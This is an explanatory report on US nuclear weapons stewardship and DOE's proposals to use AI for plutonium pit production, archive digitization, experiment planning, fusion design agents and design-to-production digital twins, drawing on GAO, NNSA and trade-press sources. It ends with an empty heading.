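A warhead needs purified plutonium for the pit at its core. The United States has not made pits regularly since 1989. Federal law now requires NNSA to be able to make at least 80 a year, and the agency aims to reach that capacity "as close to 2030 as possible", according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials had already testified in 2022 that they could not reach it by 2030, as GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) noted.

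The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires Los Alamos to be able to make at least 30 pits a year and Savannah River at least 50, according to Los Alamos Study Group's *Trump's budget proposes "a historic investment" in nuclear warheads* (2026), a press release from a group that opposes the programme. Both sites are behind schedule and over their early cost estimates. The figures below come from NNSA's budget request and GAO's 2026 review.

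| | Los Alamos | Savannah River |
|---|---|---|
| Required capability | 30 pits a year | 50 pits a year |
| Main project | New equipment in a working plutonium building | Conversion of an unfinished reactor-fuel factory |
| Early cost range | $2.7 billion to $3.9 billion | $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion |
| Latest cost figure | $5.9 billion | Possibly more than $22 billion |
| Completion | July to September 2034 (draft date) | September 2035, possibly later |
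| NNSA's request for 2027, all plutonium work at the site | $2.39 billion | $2.25 billion |

Los Alamos can make pits before its project ends. In April 2024 NNSA approved a plan to install the most important equipment first, and it now expects to reach 30 pits a year as soon as fiscal year 2028. That rate would be unreliable at first. NNSA describes the basic set of equipment, due for completion in late 2031, as enough for 30 pits a year with 50% confidence. A further set is supposed to raise the confidence to 90% and is the reason for the 2034 date.

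NNSA also wants Los Alamos to make 100 pits by the end of 2028. Its administrator, Williams, repeated that target in August 2026, according to the trade-press article *Williams* (Salem, 2026). The target is hard to reconcile with the planned rate. If Los Alamos reached 30 pits a year as early as October 2027, the start of fiscal year 2028, it would make about 38 by the end of 2028. The other 62 would have to come from earlier, slower production or from a much higher rate. NNSA has a separate objective of at least 60 pits a year at Los Alamos, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor.

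The public cannot check progress towards these goals because the number of pits is classified. In October 2024 Los Alamos finished the first war-reserve pit, meaning one certified for use in a weapon, for the W87-1, a warhead for the Air Force's new Sentinel missile. According to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*, the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said in early 2026 that Los Alamos had exceeded all its production objectives but that he could not give a number. The Washington Times (2025) reported only one known war-reserve pit finished there in the two years to October 2025, and an NNSA spokesman would not tell the newspaper whether the laboratory had met its legal requirement.

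Officials' later statements are hard to interpret. In April 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production (Salem, 2026, in *EnergySec*). In May David Beck, who runs NNSA's weapons programmes, said pit output there would triple by the end of the year, according to Exchange Monitor's *Murray questions pit master schedule* (2026). Without a starting figure, that could mean an increase from one pit to three or from ten to thirty.

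Savannah River is further behind. NNSA officials told GAO that the site's contractor has struggled to hire qualified design engineers and has missed performance targets. NNSA paid the contractor only 40% of its possible bonus for 2025, according to Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group that opposes the plant. The contractor submitted a new cost and schedule plan on 30 January 2026, and NNSA was still reviewing it months later, Exchange Monitor reported. Meanwhile, NNSA has used a "budgetary placeholder" of $25 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings*.

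NNSA has not worked out what the whole effort will cost. In 2023 GAO identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs for both sites, but Savannah River alone could now cost that much. Congress then gave NNSA until July 2025 to manage the programme according to GAO's standards for cost estimates and schedules. NNSA missed that deadline, and in April 2026 it told GAO to expect an estimate of the full life-cycle cost in December.

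### Whether purification is holding up the pits

The needs NNSA gives for its 2027 plutonium request, and the causes GAO gives for delay, mostly concern construction and staffing. Neither agency lists research into purification methods among them. Few companies can make gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium, and NNSA's other projects compete for the same suppliers. At Los Alamos, crews have to remove old equipment and install new while the building stays in operation. The laboratory also expects about 800 more workers a day to enter the plutonium area, and its production staff will need about 700,000 hours of training a year.

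However, the supply of plutonium metal is a stated concern, and better purification could help. NNSA wants to start building a metal production line at Savannah River that would supply both sites. It also plans to pay for a pilot system that makes metal inside a container, and to study whether it can restart an old recovery line. Some of this equipment comes from a programme to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium, which President Trump halted in May 2025. These plans depend on buildings and equipment, so a new purification method would help only if it were compatible with them or arrived early enough to change their design.

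A better method might still be worth having because it could recover more metal from each batch, or leave less waste and expose workers to less radiation. DOE promises only that development would be faster.

The rest of the materials challenge fits NNSA's stated problems better than the plutonium claim does. The agency's stock of high-purity depleted uranium, which it needs for warhead parts, could run out in fiscal year 2029. It has given up some old manufacturing processes for safety reasons and has not used others for more than 30 years, so it has to qualify replacements. It also runs a programme to identify materials that suppliers may stop making and to find new American sources. In each case someone has to show that a new material is as good as the old one, and an AI system that sped up this work could save time on several warheads at once.

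### Whether the country needs new pits

NNSA told Congress in 2020 that pit production was critical to maintaining the stockpile, according to GAO. Part of the argument for production is that a country without a pit factory would need many years to replace its old pits if they turned out to have a serious fault.

The more immediate demand for pits comes from new warheads. Los Alamos is already making pits for the W87-1, and NNSA has requested 2027 funding to start developing pits for the W93, the future submarine warhead. Some of this demand may be optional, since the Los Alamos Study Group expects some, possibly many, W87-1 warheads to reuse old pits.

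The case for insurance depends on how long plutonium lasts. Radioactive decay slowly damages the metal by knocking atoms out of place and leaving behind helium and other elements. In 2006 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, reviewed the weapons laboratories' research and concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. The youngest pits from the old production line are now about 37 years old, so by that estimate most of the stockpile has decades left.

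JASON was more cautious in 2019. It said research on ageing had not received enough priority and urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible as a precaution, though it did not withdraw the earlier estimate. Supporters of the new plants cite the 2019 advice, while opponents cite the earlier estimate. The two are compatible, because even if pits will probably last a century, the remaining doubt can justify some capacity to replace them. Neither document establishes whether that capacity should be 80 pits a year or much less.

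Even some members of the president's party have criticized the second plant because of its cost. According to the Arms Control Association, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked, "Do we need two plutonium pit production facilities?" Energy Department leaders also had doubts in August 2025, when the deputy secretary, James Danly, ordered a special study of pit production.

Residents and campaigners raised other objections in May 2026, at public hearings that NNSA held after losing a lawsuit over its environmental review. Tom Clements of Savannah River Site Watch, one of the groups that sued, said the agency's draft still had no realistic plan for the radioactive waste. Some local business groups spoke in favour of the plants for the jobs and spending they would bring.

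Greg Mello, who directs the Los Alamos Study Group, objects to the programme's purpose as well as its cost. He argues that new warheads provoke other countries to build more of their own and leave the United States less safe. From his point of view, faster qualification would make things worse by removing some of the delays that now limit production.

AI might be more useful in the debate about ageing pits. NNSA already pays for research on how plutonium ages, and better predictions could make it clearer how many new pits the country needs and how soon. DOE does not mention the ageing of existing pits in either version of the materials challenge.

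## Old test records and new weapons experiments

Research on how plutonium ages, like the rest of stockpile stewardship, depends on measurements. Two of the February challenges would supply more of them. The first, "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research", would use AI to turn decades of paper and film records into data that a computer can use. The second, "Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities", would use AI to help researchers at a few overbooked facilities learn more from each experiment. DOE merged the second challenge with weapon design and production in July.

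### The archive

The Department of Energy says much of its archive of weapon tests and other research, some of it unclassified, exists only as written notes, printed pages and photographs that lack the labels needed to search them properly.

A large part of the old test records is at Los Alamos, in a classified library called the National Security Research Center. Snead's *Archives for the future* (2026) puts its holdings at tens of millions of items, including the patent application for the Fat Man bomb and the technical notebook of the Soviet spy Oscar Seborer. Weapons researchers use the documents, films, photographs and microfiche every day, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *National Security Then & Now* (2024). Livermore has records of its own tests, and the two laboratories share drawings and results, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Voyage of discoveries* (2021) explains.

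Much of this material is older than digital record-keeping, and only people with security clearances may handle the classified part. Los Alamos was still advertising for staff to digitize and index classified collections in July 2026, according to Archives Gig (2026), a jobs site for archivists. In a pilot project, a new high-speed scanner saved 36 hours of staff time on six boxes of records, and Snead reports that the library expects it to do the work of eight to ten ordinary scanners.

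No computer can follow every particle in a nuclear explosion, so simulation codes contain approximations. Physicists check the codes by simulating a device that exploded decades ago and comparing the result with what instruments recorded at the time.

A code can match a test's yield, the total energy of the explosion, and still be wrong, because its errors can cancel out. For example, a code that overestimates both how hard the explosive pushes on the plutonium and how strongly the plutonium resists might give the right yield for the old device but the wrong one for a device with slightly different parts. More detailed records, such as how fast the chain reaction grew, make canceling errors easier to spot. A searchable archive might also turn up forgotten tests of devices that resemble an aged or altered warhead more closely than the ones physicists already use.

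### From an old drawing to a simulation

Before a modern code can simulate an old device, someone has to enter the shape, size and material of every part that matters. DOE wants AI to do most of this work. Character recognition would read the text, and vision models would interpret photographs and drawings. Other software would pick out useful facts, such as a thickness or a density, and infer solid shapes from flat drawings. It would then mesh each shape, or divide it into small cells, so that the code can calculate the pressure and temperature in each one. Finally, it would link the finished model to the records of how the device performed.

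The Department of Energy expects the system to reduce manual cataloguing "by an order of magnitude" and wants it to process the most valuable records first. The department cites no example of software that has turned an old weapon drawing into a working simulation.

The search part already exists in some form. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, a Los Alamos tool that runs on the laboratory's classified network. Its developers first interviewed weapons experts and mapped the concepts they used and the connections between them. They then tried to attach documents to this map automatically, but older character recognition often misread the pages, so the software filed them under the wrong subjects. Tiffany Clendenin, who manages the programme, said people would do the job better, but a person would need something like 2,000 years to do it.

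In the past two years the team has rescanned documents with better software and used large language models to produce summaries and keywords that weapons experts can review. Researchers can now question a chatbot that answers with results from more than two million documents. The library next door holds tens of millions of items, so the chatbot probably still can't search most of the collection. Even if DOE did cut the 2,000 years of cataloguing by a factor of ten, the work would still take 200 people one year.

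### What Livermore found when it rescanned its films

The best public evidence on digitizing test records comes from a project that began long before the Genesis Mission. The United States made about 10,000 films of its atmospheric nuclear tests, and most of the films ended up in boxes at Los Alamos. Greg Spriggs, a weapons physicist at Livermore, set out to save them. New Hampshire Public Radio reported that some canisters already smelled of vinegar, a sign that the film was decomposing. His team used scanners that move old film without gripping the holes along its edges.

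By 2017 the team had recovered about 6,500 films and scanned 4,200 of them, The Verge reported. Analysis was much slower. Spriggs had reanalysed 400 to 500 films in about five years. At that pace, all 6,500 would take 65 to 80 years.

Spriggs started because one of his computer models kept failing. The cause was a wrong cloud height in the old data. He then noticed that recorded yields were wrong too.

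Small measurement errors can cause much larger errors in yield estimates. One standard way to estimate the yield of an explosion in air is to measure how fast the fireball grows, using the relation E ≈ ρR⁵/t², where E is the energy, ρ the density of the air, R the fireball's radius and t the time since the explosion. Because the radius is raised to the fifth power, measuring it 2% too large makes the estimated yield about 10% too high.

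The mistakes were in the original records, so even a DOE pipeline that copied every page perfectly would have reproduced them. Spriggs could correct them because the films survived and he could remeasure them. An archive built mainly from summary reports would be easier to search but harder to correct, so DOE would do better to digitize the raw measurements along with the conclusions people drew from them.

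### Misread numbers and assembled secrets

AI will add some errors of its own. A misread word in a report is usually harmless because the rest of the sentence reveals the mistake. But a misplaced decimal point in a drawing gives a part the wrong thickness, and the code will simulate the wrong device without flagging an error. Drawings can also mislead because engineers revised them, used different units, and sometimes built a part slightly differently from the plan. If a page is illegible, a generative model may supply a plausible number instead of leaving a gap.

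Such errors would be hardest to find when someone trains a surrogate model on thousands of extracted records, because they will not look at most of them. A physicist who studies one old test will probably look at the original drawing. DOE asks for quality checks but sets no acceptable error rate. At the least, every extracted number should be linked to an image of the page it came from.

Secrecy is a different problem, because documents that each reveal little may together explain how a weapon works. US classification rules allow officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the individual facts do not. The same logic applies to people with clearances, who may see only what their own work requires. Old filing systems crudely enforced this limit because they were hard to search. A tool that cross-references drawings, materials and test results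 is useful because it removes that barrier.

Bartman reports that one obstacle for Terrier's developers was ensuring that users had the right clearance and a need to know. Terrier's design makes this easier because a search tool can check a user's permissions before it displays a document. A model trained on the whole archive is harder to control, since information from a restricted drawing may influence its answer to almost any question. A central archive would also be a more valuable target for a spy like Seborer, who was limited to the papers he could reach.

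The Department of Energy wants access controls that work across classification levels. It also promises more "transparency and accountability in nuclear stewardship", without saying for whom. The Livermore project put about 60 declassified films on YouTube, but records detailed enough to simulate a weapon are unlikely to be made public.

### Four places that stand in for explosive tests

The laboratories cannot use old tests to answer every question about a part first made after 1992, so they also need new experiments. Much of this work takes place at four facilities. The annual numbers below are approximate and vary from year to year.

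| Facility | What happens there | What scientists measure | Experiments a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT), Los Alamos | High explosive crushes a mock-up of a warhead's first stage, usually with a substitute for the plutonium | X-ray images of the inside as it implodes | About ten or fewer large tests |
| National Ignition Facility (NIF), Livermore | Lasers heat and compress a tiny target | Fusion output, X-rays, neutrons and the behaviour of materials at extreme pressure | About 400, of which only dozens attempt ignition |
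| Z machine, Sandia | A huge electrical pulse crushes a target or produces X-rays | How materials respond to pressure and how they absorb X-rays | About 150 |
| Underground laboratory, Nevada | High explosive shocks real plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction | How the plutonium moves, compresses and breaks up | One or two |

Metal under such high pressure flows almost like a liquid, so scientists call the DARHT experiments hydrodynamic. The facility was the first that could take several sharp X-ray images of the inside of a fast-moving, dense object in one experiment, according to *DARHT*, a Los Alamos presentation. Physicists can compare those images with the shapes their codes predict. The Nevada experiments are rarer and more expensive, but they use the actual metal.

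Ignition, in which a NIF target gives off more fusion energy than the laser delivered to it, has made the facility more useful for weapons work. Scientists can use the burst of neutrons to test whether a part would survive a nearby nuclear explosion (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that one recent shot supported certification that the W87-1 warhead could survive such an explosion. According to AFCEA, a defence technology association, another shot exposed weapons-grade plutonium to fusion neutrons for the first time and produced 3.6 megajoules from 2.065 megajoules of laser energy. The plutonium samples came from a late-1980s pit and a newly made one.

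DOE blames the backlog of experiments on slow ways of designing, documenting and analysing them. The facilities' accounts suggest other causes too, mostly the facilities' age and funding. Debris from NIF's experiments has been damaging its optics, and Brunton, the facility's director, says funding for upkeep came too late for managers to deal with the risk. They temporarily lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules. In February 2026 crews were halfway through refurbishing the 32 worst-affected of the 192 beamlines, and the other 160 will take a few more years.

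Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that DARHT's accelerator is about 25 years old and that many of its parts need replacing or soon will, while demand for experiments is higher than ever. Gibson (2026) recounts in *Challenges accepted* that DARHT test 3681 took place only after eight years of obstacles.

The laboratories are waiting for construction in Nevada. NNSA requested $154 million for 2027 to enlarge the underground complex. The project's only funding the year before was $53 million from a separate law. NNSA also requested $92 million for work on the facilities for ZEUS, a test bed that will send neutrons into plutonium during subcritical experiments. Representative Susie Lee of Nevada warned in April that unstable funding could delay both projects, according to Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary Stresses Importance Of NNSS And Non-Explosive Tests*.

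Scheduling software could help decide which experiments should get the scarce slots and shorten the preparation and analysis for them, but it cannot repair optics or dig tunnels.

### The "facility operating system"

The Department of Energy proposes an AI "facility operating system" in which AI agents would plan and schedule experiments. A digital twin, a computer model of the facility updated with live data, could check whether a planned setup would work. During and after the experiment, software would combine the measurements with simulations, so that each shot "yields maximum information with minimal turnaround".

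DOE does not define "maximum information", but there is a standard way to choose the most informative experiment. The software starts with a range of possible values for each unknown, such as how strongly a metal resists compression. It simulates the possible results of each candidate experiment and calculates how much each result would narrow the range. It then recommends the experiment that would narrow the range most on average. After the experiment, the software uses the real result to narrow the range and repeats the process. To save computing time, it can use a fast, rough simulation to screen thousands of options and a slow, detailed one to check the best few.

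The promise to "steer execution in real time" must mean making changes before or between shots, such as correcting the alignment, postponing a shot because an instrument is not ready, or changing the next shot in light of the last. Neither a person nor a language model can adjust a shot once it has begun, because a NIF laser pulse lasts billionths of a second and an implosion at DARHT lasts millionths. Steering could be valuable at NIF, which fires hundreds of shots a year. It would matter less in Nevada, where the next experiment may be a year away and the main decisions come long before the day of the experiment.

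DOE also wants "transparent approval gates", points at which the software must stop until a person agrees to the next step, along with logs of what it did. These are minimum safeguards at a facility that sets off explosives or handles plutonium. A gate helps only if the person has the time and knowledge to disagree. If agents prepare ten times as many plans and the same few physicists approve them, the approvals will either hold up the work or become a formality.

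The department claims that the system would both increase the number of experiments and cut "the number of costly physical tests required". Both are possible if each question takes fewer experiments, so that the facilities can answer more questions. But some repetition is worth keeping. Weapons simulations need accurate values for opacity, which is how strongly hot matter blocks X-rays. Measurements of opacity at the Z machine gave unexpected results, and according to Brunton, scientists are now checking them at NIF with a new instrument. An AI planner that relied too heavily on existing theory would have predicted that neither experiment would reveal much, and might have recommended something else.

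### AI planning in fusion research

There are no public examples of AI running a hydrotest or a subcritical experiment. The closest published work is on NIF's fusion targets, where much of the physics is unclassified.

In December 2022, a week before NIF first achieved ignition, its designers gave their plan to a machine-learning team at Livermore, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. The team's model combined simulations, deep learning and data from earlier shots. Before the shot, it calculated a probability of ignition above 70%, according to the resulting Science article, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (2025). Inside Telecom's *AI's Helping Scientists Tame Nuclear Fusion's Chaos* puts the figure at 74%.

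The team made the forecast in advance and it was right, which is much better than explaining a result afterwards. But one success is weak evidence that the 74% figure was accurate. If the model gave that probability to a hundred different shots, about 74 should ignite, and checking this would take many more forecasts. Kelli Humbird, who co-wrote the article, said the model was attractive because it could help choose future experiments that "maximize our probability of success each time". That goal differs slightly from learning as much as possible, since a shot that is almost certain to work teaches relatively little.

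A more recent project lets AI agents do the designing. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the three weapons laboratories in which several agents built on large language models divide up the work. One proposes designs, one edits the input files for a physics code, one runs the jobs on a supercomputer, and one trains a fast surrogate model on the results. A planning agent coordinates them. The researchers gave each agent a limited set of tools because they found this more reliable than letting it write and run arbitrary code.

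The task was to choose the thicknesses of the layers in a fuel capsule. The surrogate learned from about 3,000 simulations, and training a model of this kind took about an hour on four processors. An agent then looked at images of the surrogate's predictions, reasoned about what was wrong with each design, and picked 20 new ones. It repeated this for nine rounds, producing 180 designs. A design succeeded if the fuel became hot and dense enough for the fusion reaction to sustain itself. Early designs failed, but all 20 in the ninth round succeeded.

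This success was only in simulation, as nobody made the capsule or fired a laser at it. The training simulations were also one-dimensional, so they treated the capsule as a perfect sphere. Real capsules often fail because they collapse unevenly or because shell material mixes into the fuel. NIF's two best shots, both in 2025, used a new type of capsule that, according to Brunton, appears to tolerate such mixing better. Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that a more traditional optimization program would also have solved their problem. They think the advantage of agents is that they are flexible and that a scientist can read their reasoning and intervene.

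Jon Belof, the physicist leading the project, said in Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* that agents might pursue hundreds or thousands of design concepts at once, compared with three or four today. NIF can try ignition only dozens of times a year, so if Belof is right, choosing which designs to test will matter more than producing them. NNSA's simulation programme pays for the work, and the magazine mentions weapons certification as a possible later use.

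In related work at Los Alamos, the physicist Radha Bahukutumbi is training language models to solve problems and find new concepts in laser fusion, according to Gibson (2026), *When AI meets fusion*. Researchers want help because the physics is too complex to predict reliably, so progress has come from a mix of simulation and systematic trial and error, according to *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Inertial Confinement Fusion*, a conference abstract on fine-tuning such models with the chipmaker NVIDIA.

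### Explosive testing: the current position

All this work is supposed to make nuclear explosions unnecessary. But at the end of October 2025, President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the department does not test nuclear weapons. DOE tests them in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought the president meant explosions and others missile flights, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

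No explosive test followed in the next 11 months. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026) reported that NNSA's largest budget request ever had no line for nuclear testing, though it included money for more flight tests with non-nuclear assemblies. The request still describes part of NNSA's work as "certifying weapons without nuclear explosive testing". The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate has never approved it, so the moratorium is a policy that a president can change. Members of Congress raised nuclear testing again in the 2027 budget hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service.

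### Whether better data makes a test less likely

One view is that better data removes the technical reason to test. Scientists used to learn how materials behave at extreme temperatures and pressures from underground explosions, and much of that work moved to NIF (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025). The more the laboratories learn from old records and new experiments, the more easily their directors can tell the president each year that no explosive test is needed.

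The archive strengthens a second argument against testing. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up. The United States has data from more than a thousand tests, and China from about 45 known ones. Anything that makes the American records more useful increases that lead, so the country would give up more by resuming tests.

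Findings from better data could also give supporters of nuclear testing specific doubts to cite, even though the findings would not make any warhead worse. A review of old records may show that a trusted code matched a yield that was wrong, as some of the yields in Spriggs's films were. A new experiment may reveal a fault that smaller tests cannot resolve. Software that accurately reports the uncertainty in its results, as DOE says it should, may show more uncertainty than officials would like.

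New designs are probably the greater source of pressure to test. If faster experiments and simulations encourage NNSA to develop weapons less like anything the laboratories exploded before 1992, the agency will be relying on its codes where it has the least evidence that they are accurate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports that the 2027 request includes $499 million for a new programme to design, prototype and demonstrate advanced systems. The same data may therefore weaken the case for testing old warheads but help create a case for testing new ones a few years later.

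The main argument for resuming explosive nuclear tests is now about other countries, so data about American warheads cannot refute it. Williams (2026) told Congress in April that State Department reporting indicated China had carried out explosive nuclear tests and tried to hide them. Anyone who takes "equal basis" literally could conclude that the United States should test too, even if its laboratories see no technical need.

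On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off a large chemical explosion in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small underground nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a bomb goes off inside a large cavity to weaken the shaking that reaches distant seismometers. China allegedly uses this method. Better detection could confirm the accusation and strengthen the call for American tests, or it could show that some suspicious tremors were not nuclear tests.

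## Moving warheads from design to production

In "Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence", the Department of Energy proposes using AI to speed up the handoff of weapons from the laboratories that design them to the plants that make them. NNSA calls the laboratories design agencies and the plants production agencies, although a site can be both, like Los Alamos, which designs weapons and also makes plutonium pits. DOE talks about new weapons more openly here than anywhere else on the February list, promising to deliver them "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost".

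### Why parts go back and forth

The laboratories design parts to meet the military's requirements, and the plants work out how to make them in quantity. According to GAO's *Assessments of Nuclear Weapon Acquisitions* (2024), NNSA already puts experts from both on joint "product realization teams", which manage the technical work on components. The W80-4, the refurbished cruise missile warhead, had 45 of these teams in July 2024. Each part goes through a series of design and readiness reviews, and NNSA managers decide after certain reviews whether it can enter the next stage.

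Parts often go back to the designers because making a few good ones is much easier than making many. A machinist at a laboratory might produce ten good copies of a bracket by adjusting the machine each time. When a plant makes hundreds, with different staff following a written procedure, many may come out slightly the wrong size. Either the designers allow more variation in size and check that the bracket is still strong enough, or the plant builds better tools. NNSA officials told GAO that some programmes set optimistic schedules because they relied on the laboratories' experience of small-scale manufacturing.

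Staff at the Kansas City plant had to develop several versions of the tooling for a B61-12 bomb component before they could make the part and certify it. They managed this by planning time for the extra rounds and consulting the designers regularly.

Some parts also enter development before they are ready. NNSA rates technologies on a nine-level scale and now requires the critical ones to reach level 5 before full development starts. When full development of the W80-4 started, only five of the 42 technologies that NNSA's cost office was tracking had reached level 5. In the W87-1 programme, a December 2022 review found that the designs of some components, including cables, were behind schedule, and engineers had to redesign some of them significantly.

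NNSA has no full written procedure for deciding which technologies count as critical. It agreed in 2024 to write one but had not finished by March 2026, according to GAO. Software that coordinates dozens of teams would need this kind of procedure, because someone has to specify which parts matter most.

### What delays have cost

The W80-4 warhead is the clearest current example of a costly delay. GAO reports that NNSA raised its cost estimate by about $1.8 billion, to $13 billion, between February 2019, when the programme entered development, and March 2023. NNSA also postponed the first complete warhead by two years, to September 2027. Its independent cost office thought June 2028 was more likely.

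NNSA blamed the pandemic, slow hiring at some sites and technical problems with components, but did not say how much each contributed. The original date may also have been unrealistic, since the programme's own risk analysis had supported a later one. Of these causes, a better handoff could prevent only the component problems, so the $1.8 billion is an upper limit on what DOE's proposal might have saved, and the actual saving would probably have been much smaller.

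NNSA also had to replace a faulty part that it had bought from an outside supplier for both the B61-12 and the W88 Alt 370. The replacement delayed both programmes and added about $850 million to their combined cost. A shared computer model of the laboratories and plants would probably have missed the fault, because it would have been built on the assumption that the part met its specification. NNSA's remedy was to test electronic parts earlier and keep a list of approved ones.

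### The "nuclear security enterprise twin"

The Department of Energy's (DOE's) proposed "nuclear security enterprise twin" would link models of the weapon to models of the factories. Surrogate models would predict, for example, how a part behaves under heat or vibration. DOE wants them to be "physics-constrained", which normally means building in known laws, such as the conservation of energy, so that the models do not have to learn everything from data. Digital twins of the plants would predict how long a part takes to make, what it costs and how many copies fail inspection.

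AI agents would then adjust the design and the manufacturing process together. An agent might find that a slightly thicker version of the bracket still fits, survives the vibration and can be made on a machine the plant already owns. At present, engineers might discover this only after a failed production run, a report and a redesign.

The agents would look for the design d and process p that minimize the cost C(d, p), while keeping the probability that the part meets its requirements above some threshold. If a laboratory fixes d first, the plant can only look for the best p for that design. If the models are accurate, searching for both at once can never give a worse answer and will often give a better one.

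Accuracy will be hard to achieve, partly because the plants have little data. They make small numbers of many different parts, unlike a car factory, which makes the same part millions of times. NNSA officials told GAO that the plants have not made some older components in the past 30 years. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have been working on machine learning with sparse data since 2019 in a project called Vidya. The project also develops models whose predictions people can explain and check.

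DOE would also have to get data moving between the sites' classified networks, which may be difficult because different contractors run the sites.

### Certification by model

DOE predicts "a revolution in weapons design and production" once it has built an "AI-integrated Certification Environment", which would replace "traditional document-based processes" with "model-driven decision-making".

According to GAO, the system that governs product realization contained 21 sets of federal requirements, nine contractor agreements and 90 supporting tools in July 2024. Engineers show that a part meets its requirements by assembling drawings, analyses and test results for reviewers to read. If this evidence were in a shared model instead of separate documents, each requirement could be linked to the calculation or test that shows it is met. When the military changed a requirement, the software could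 list every part and test result affected.

Replacing paperwork this way seems sensible and fairly safe. Accepting a model's prediction where engineers now insist on a physical test would be riskier, and "model-driven decision-making" could mean that too. As in the materials challenge, DOE does not say which tests it would drop.

Engineers already make some decisions from models alone. The W93, the future submarine warhead, will be carried in a new reentry body (the shell that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere), which will put new mechanical stresses on the warhead. NNSA expects no flight data on that shell until March 2027, so designers have been using model-based estimates. Sandia National Laboratories flew a small research rocket called Atrax to measure vibration during reentry. Ross Wagnild, a Sandia engineer, told Sandia Lab News that the flight was improving confidence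 in the simulation tools for the W93. Sandia's *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* reports that the measurements reduced uncertainty about the aerodynamic forces that shake the inside of a vehicle.

Automated searching worsens one of the ways that errors in a surrogate model could affect a certification decision. Suppose a thousand versions of a part are equally strong, and the surrogate's strength estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2%. An agent that picks the version with the highest estimate will choose one that looks about 6.5% stronger than it is, because it has in effect searched for the largest error. In practice, the errors for similar designs tend to go in the same direction, which reduces this effect, but an optimizer will still favour designs that the model overrates.

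Running the full simulation on the winning design would catch many of these mistakes, but not errors the surrogate had inherited from the simulation. An audit log would not help much, because it would record which model produced a number but not whether the number was right.

A surrogate is also less reliable for anything unlike its training data. The W80-4 will contain 3D-printed components, which no weapon in the stockpile has used. Officials told GAO they were confident in these components because of peer-reviewed tests of them and experience with similar parts already in the stockpile. A model trained mostly on conventionally made parts could not have provided that evidence.

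One safeguard would be to keep some physical test results away from the agents and use them only to check the final design.

### New weapons in a fraction of the time

For warheads already in service, the proposal is mostly about efficiency. Engineers refurbishing a warhead keep much of the original design, know how it behaved in the old tests, and need new parts that match it. Fewer rounds of rework would save money without giving the military anything new.

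The promise to deliver new weapons in a fraction of the usual time is more ambitious, and DOE does not specify the fraction. The W93 entered its feasibility study in May 2022, and NNSA expects the first unit in the mid-2030s, roughly 13 years later. In 2024, NNSA estimated the programme's total cost at $20.9 billion to $24.8 billion. Nobody has published how much of the schedule is taken up by exchanges between laboratories and plants, but if it were a quarter, eliminating them would save about three years.

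Much of the rest depends on buildings, materials and the military. GAO found that, as of June 2025, NNSA's major construction projects with approved budgets and schedules were a combined $4.8 billion over cost and 30 years late, up from $2.1 billion and nine years in 2023. The W93 also depends on the delayed pit plants. Warhead programmes often have to wait for the Air Force or Navy to supply missiles for flight tests.

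NNSA's quickest recent delivery was the B61-13 bomb, which the Defense Department announced in October 2023. NNSA finished the first one 19 months later, in May 2025, which Williams told Congress was almost a year early. The work was fast because the B61-13 is a variant of an existing bomb and uses the B61-12's production line. Reusing proven designs may therefore save more time than designing new ones faster, although it limits how different the weapon can be.

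NNSA is also reorganizing its research to produce new weapons sooner. Its 2027 budget request would combine four existing activities in a programme called Rapid and Advanced Capabilities. NNSA says the programme will pursue "design, prototyping, and accelerated testing" and pass proven concepts to the office that manages warhead production programmes. Congress had required such a programme in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that the request is for $499 million, up from $305 million for the same offices the year before.

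The weapons-development team that NNSA set up in 2025 is part of the same push. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities*, the team is meant to respond more quickly to changing deterrence requirements. The Arms Control Association reads a separate $100 million budget line for "futures" as a hint of three new weapons. One is air-delivered, probably for attacking bunkers, and the other two may be a warhead study called WXX and a future warhead for use at sea.

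The Rapid and Advanced Capabilities programme would produce prototypes, and the Genesis challenge's enterprise twin would help turn them into something a plant can make. Faster prototyping could move the delay to a later stage, because a laboratory that builds a prototype in a year has shown only that it can make a few. Some of the optimistic schedules were based on that kind of evidence.

The law also deliberately slows the process. NNSA has to ask Congress for authorization and money before it starts designing a new or modified weapon, and it needs the president's approval before producing one. Some early research on components can go ahead without specific authorization. If AI allowed that research to produce a nearly finished design, Congress would be voting later in the process than it used to, when the weapon would be harder to stop.

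### Aires Tide

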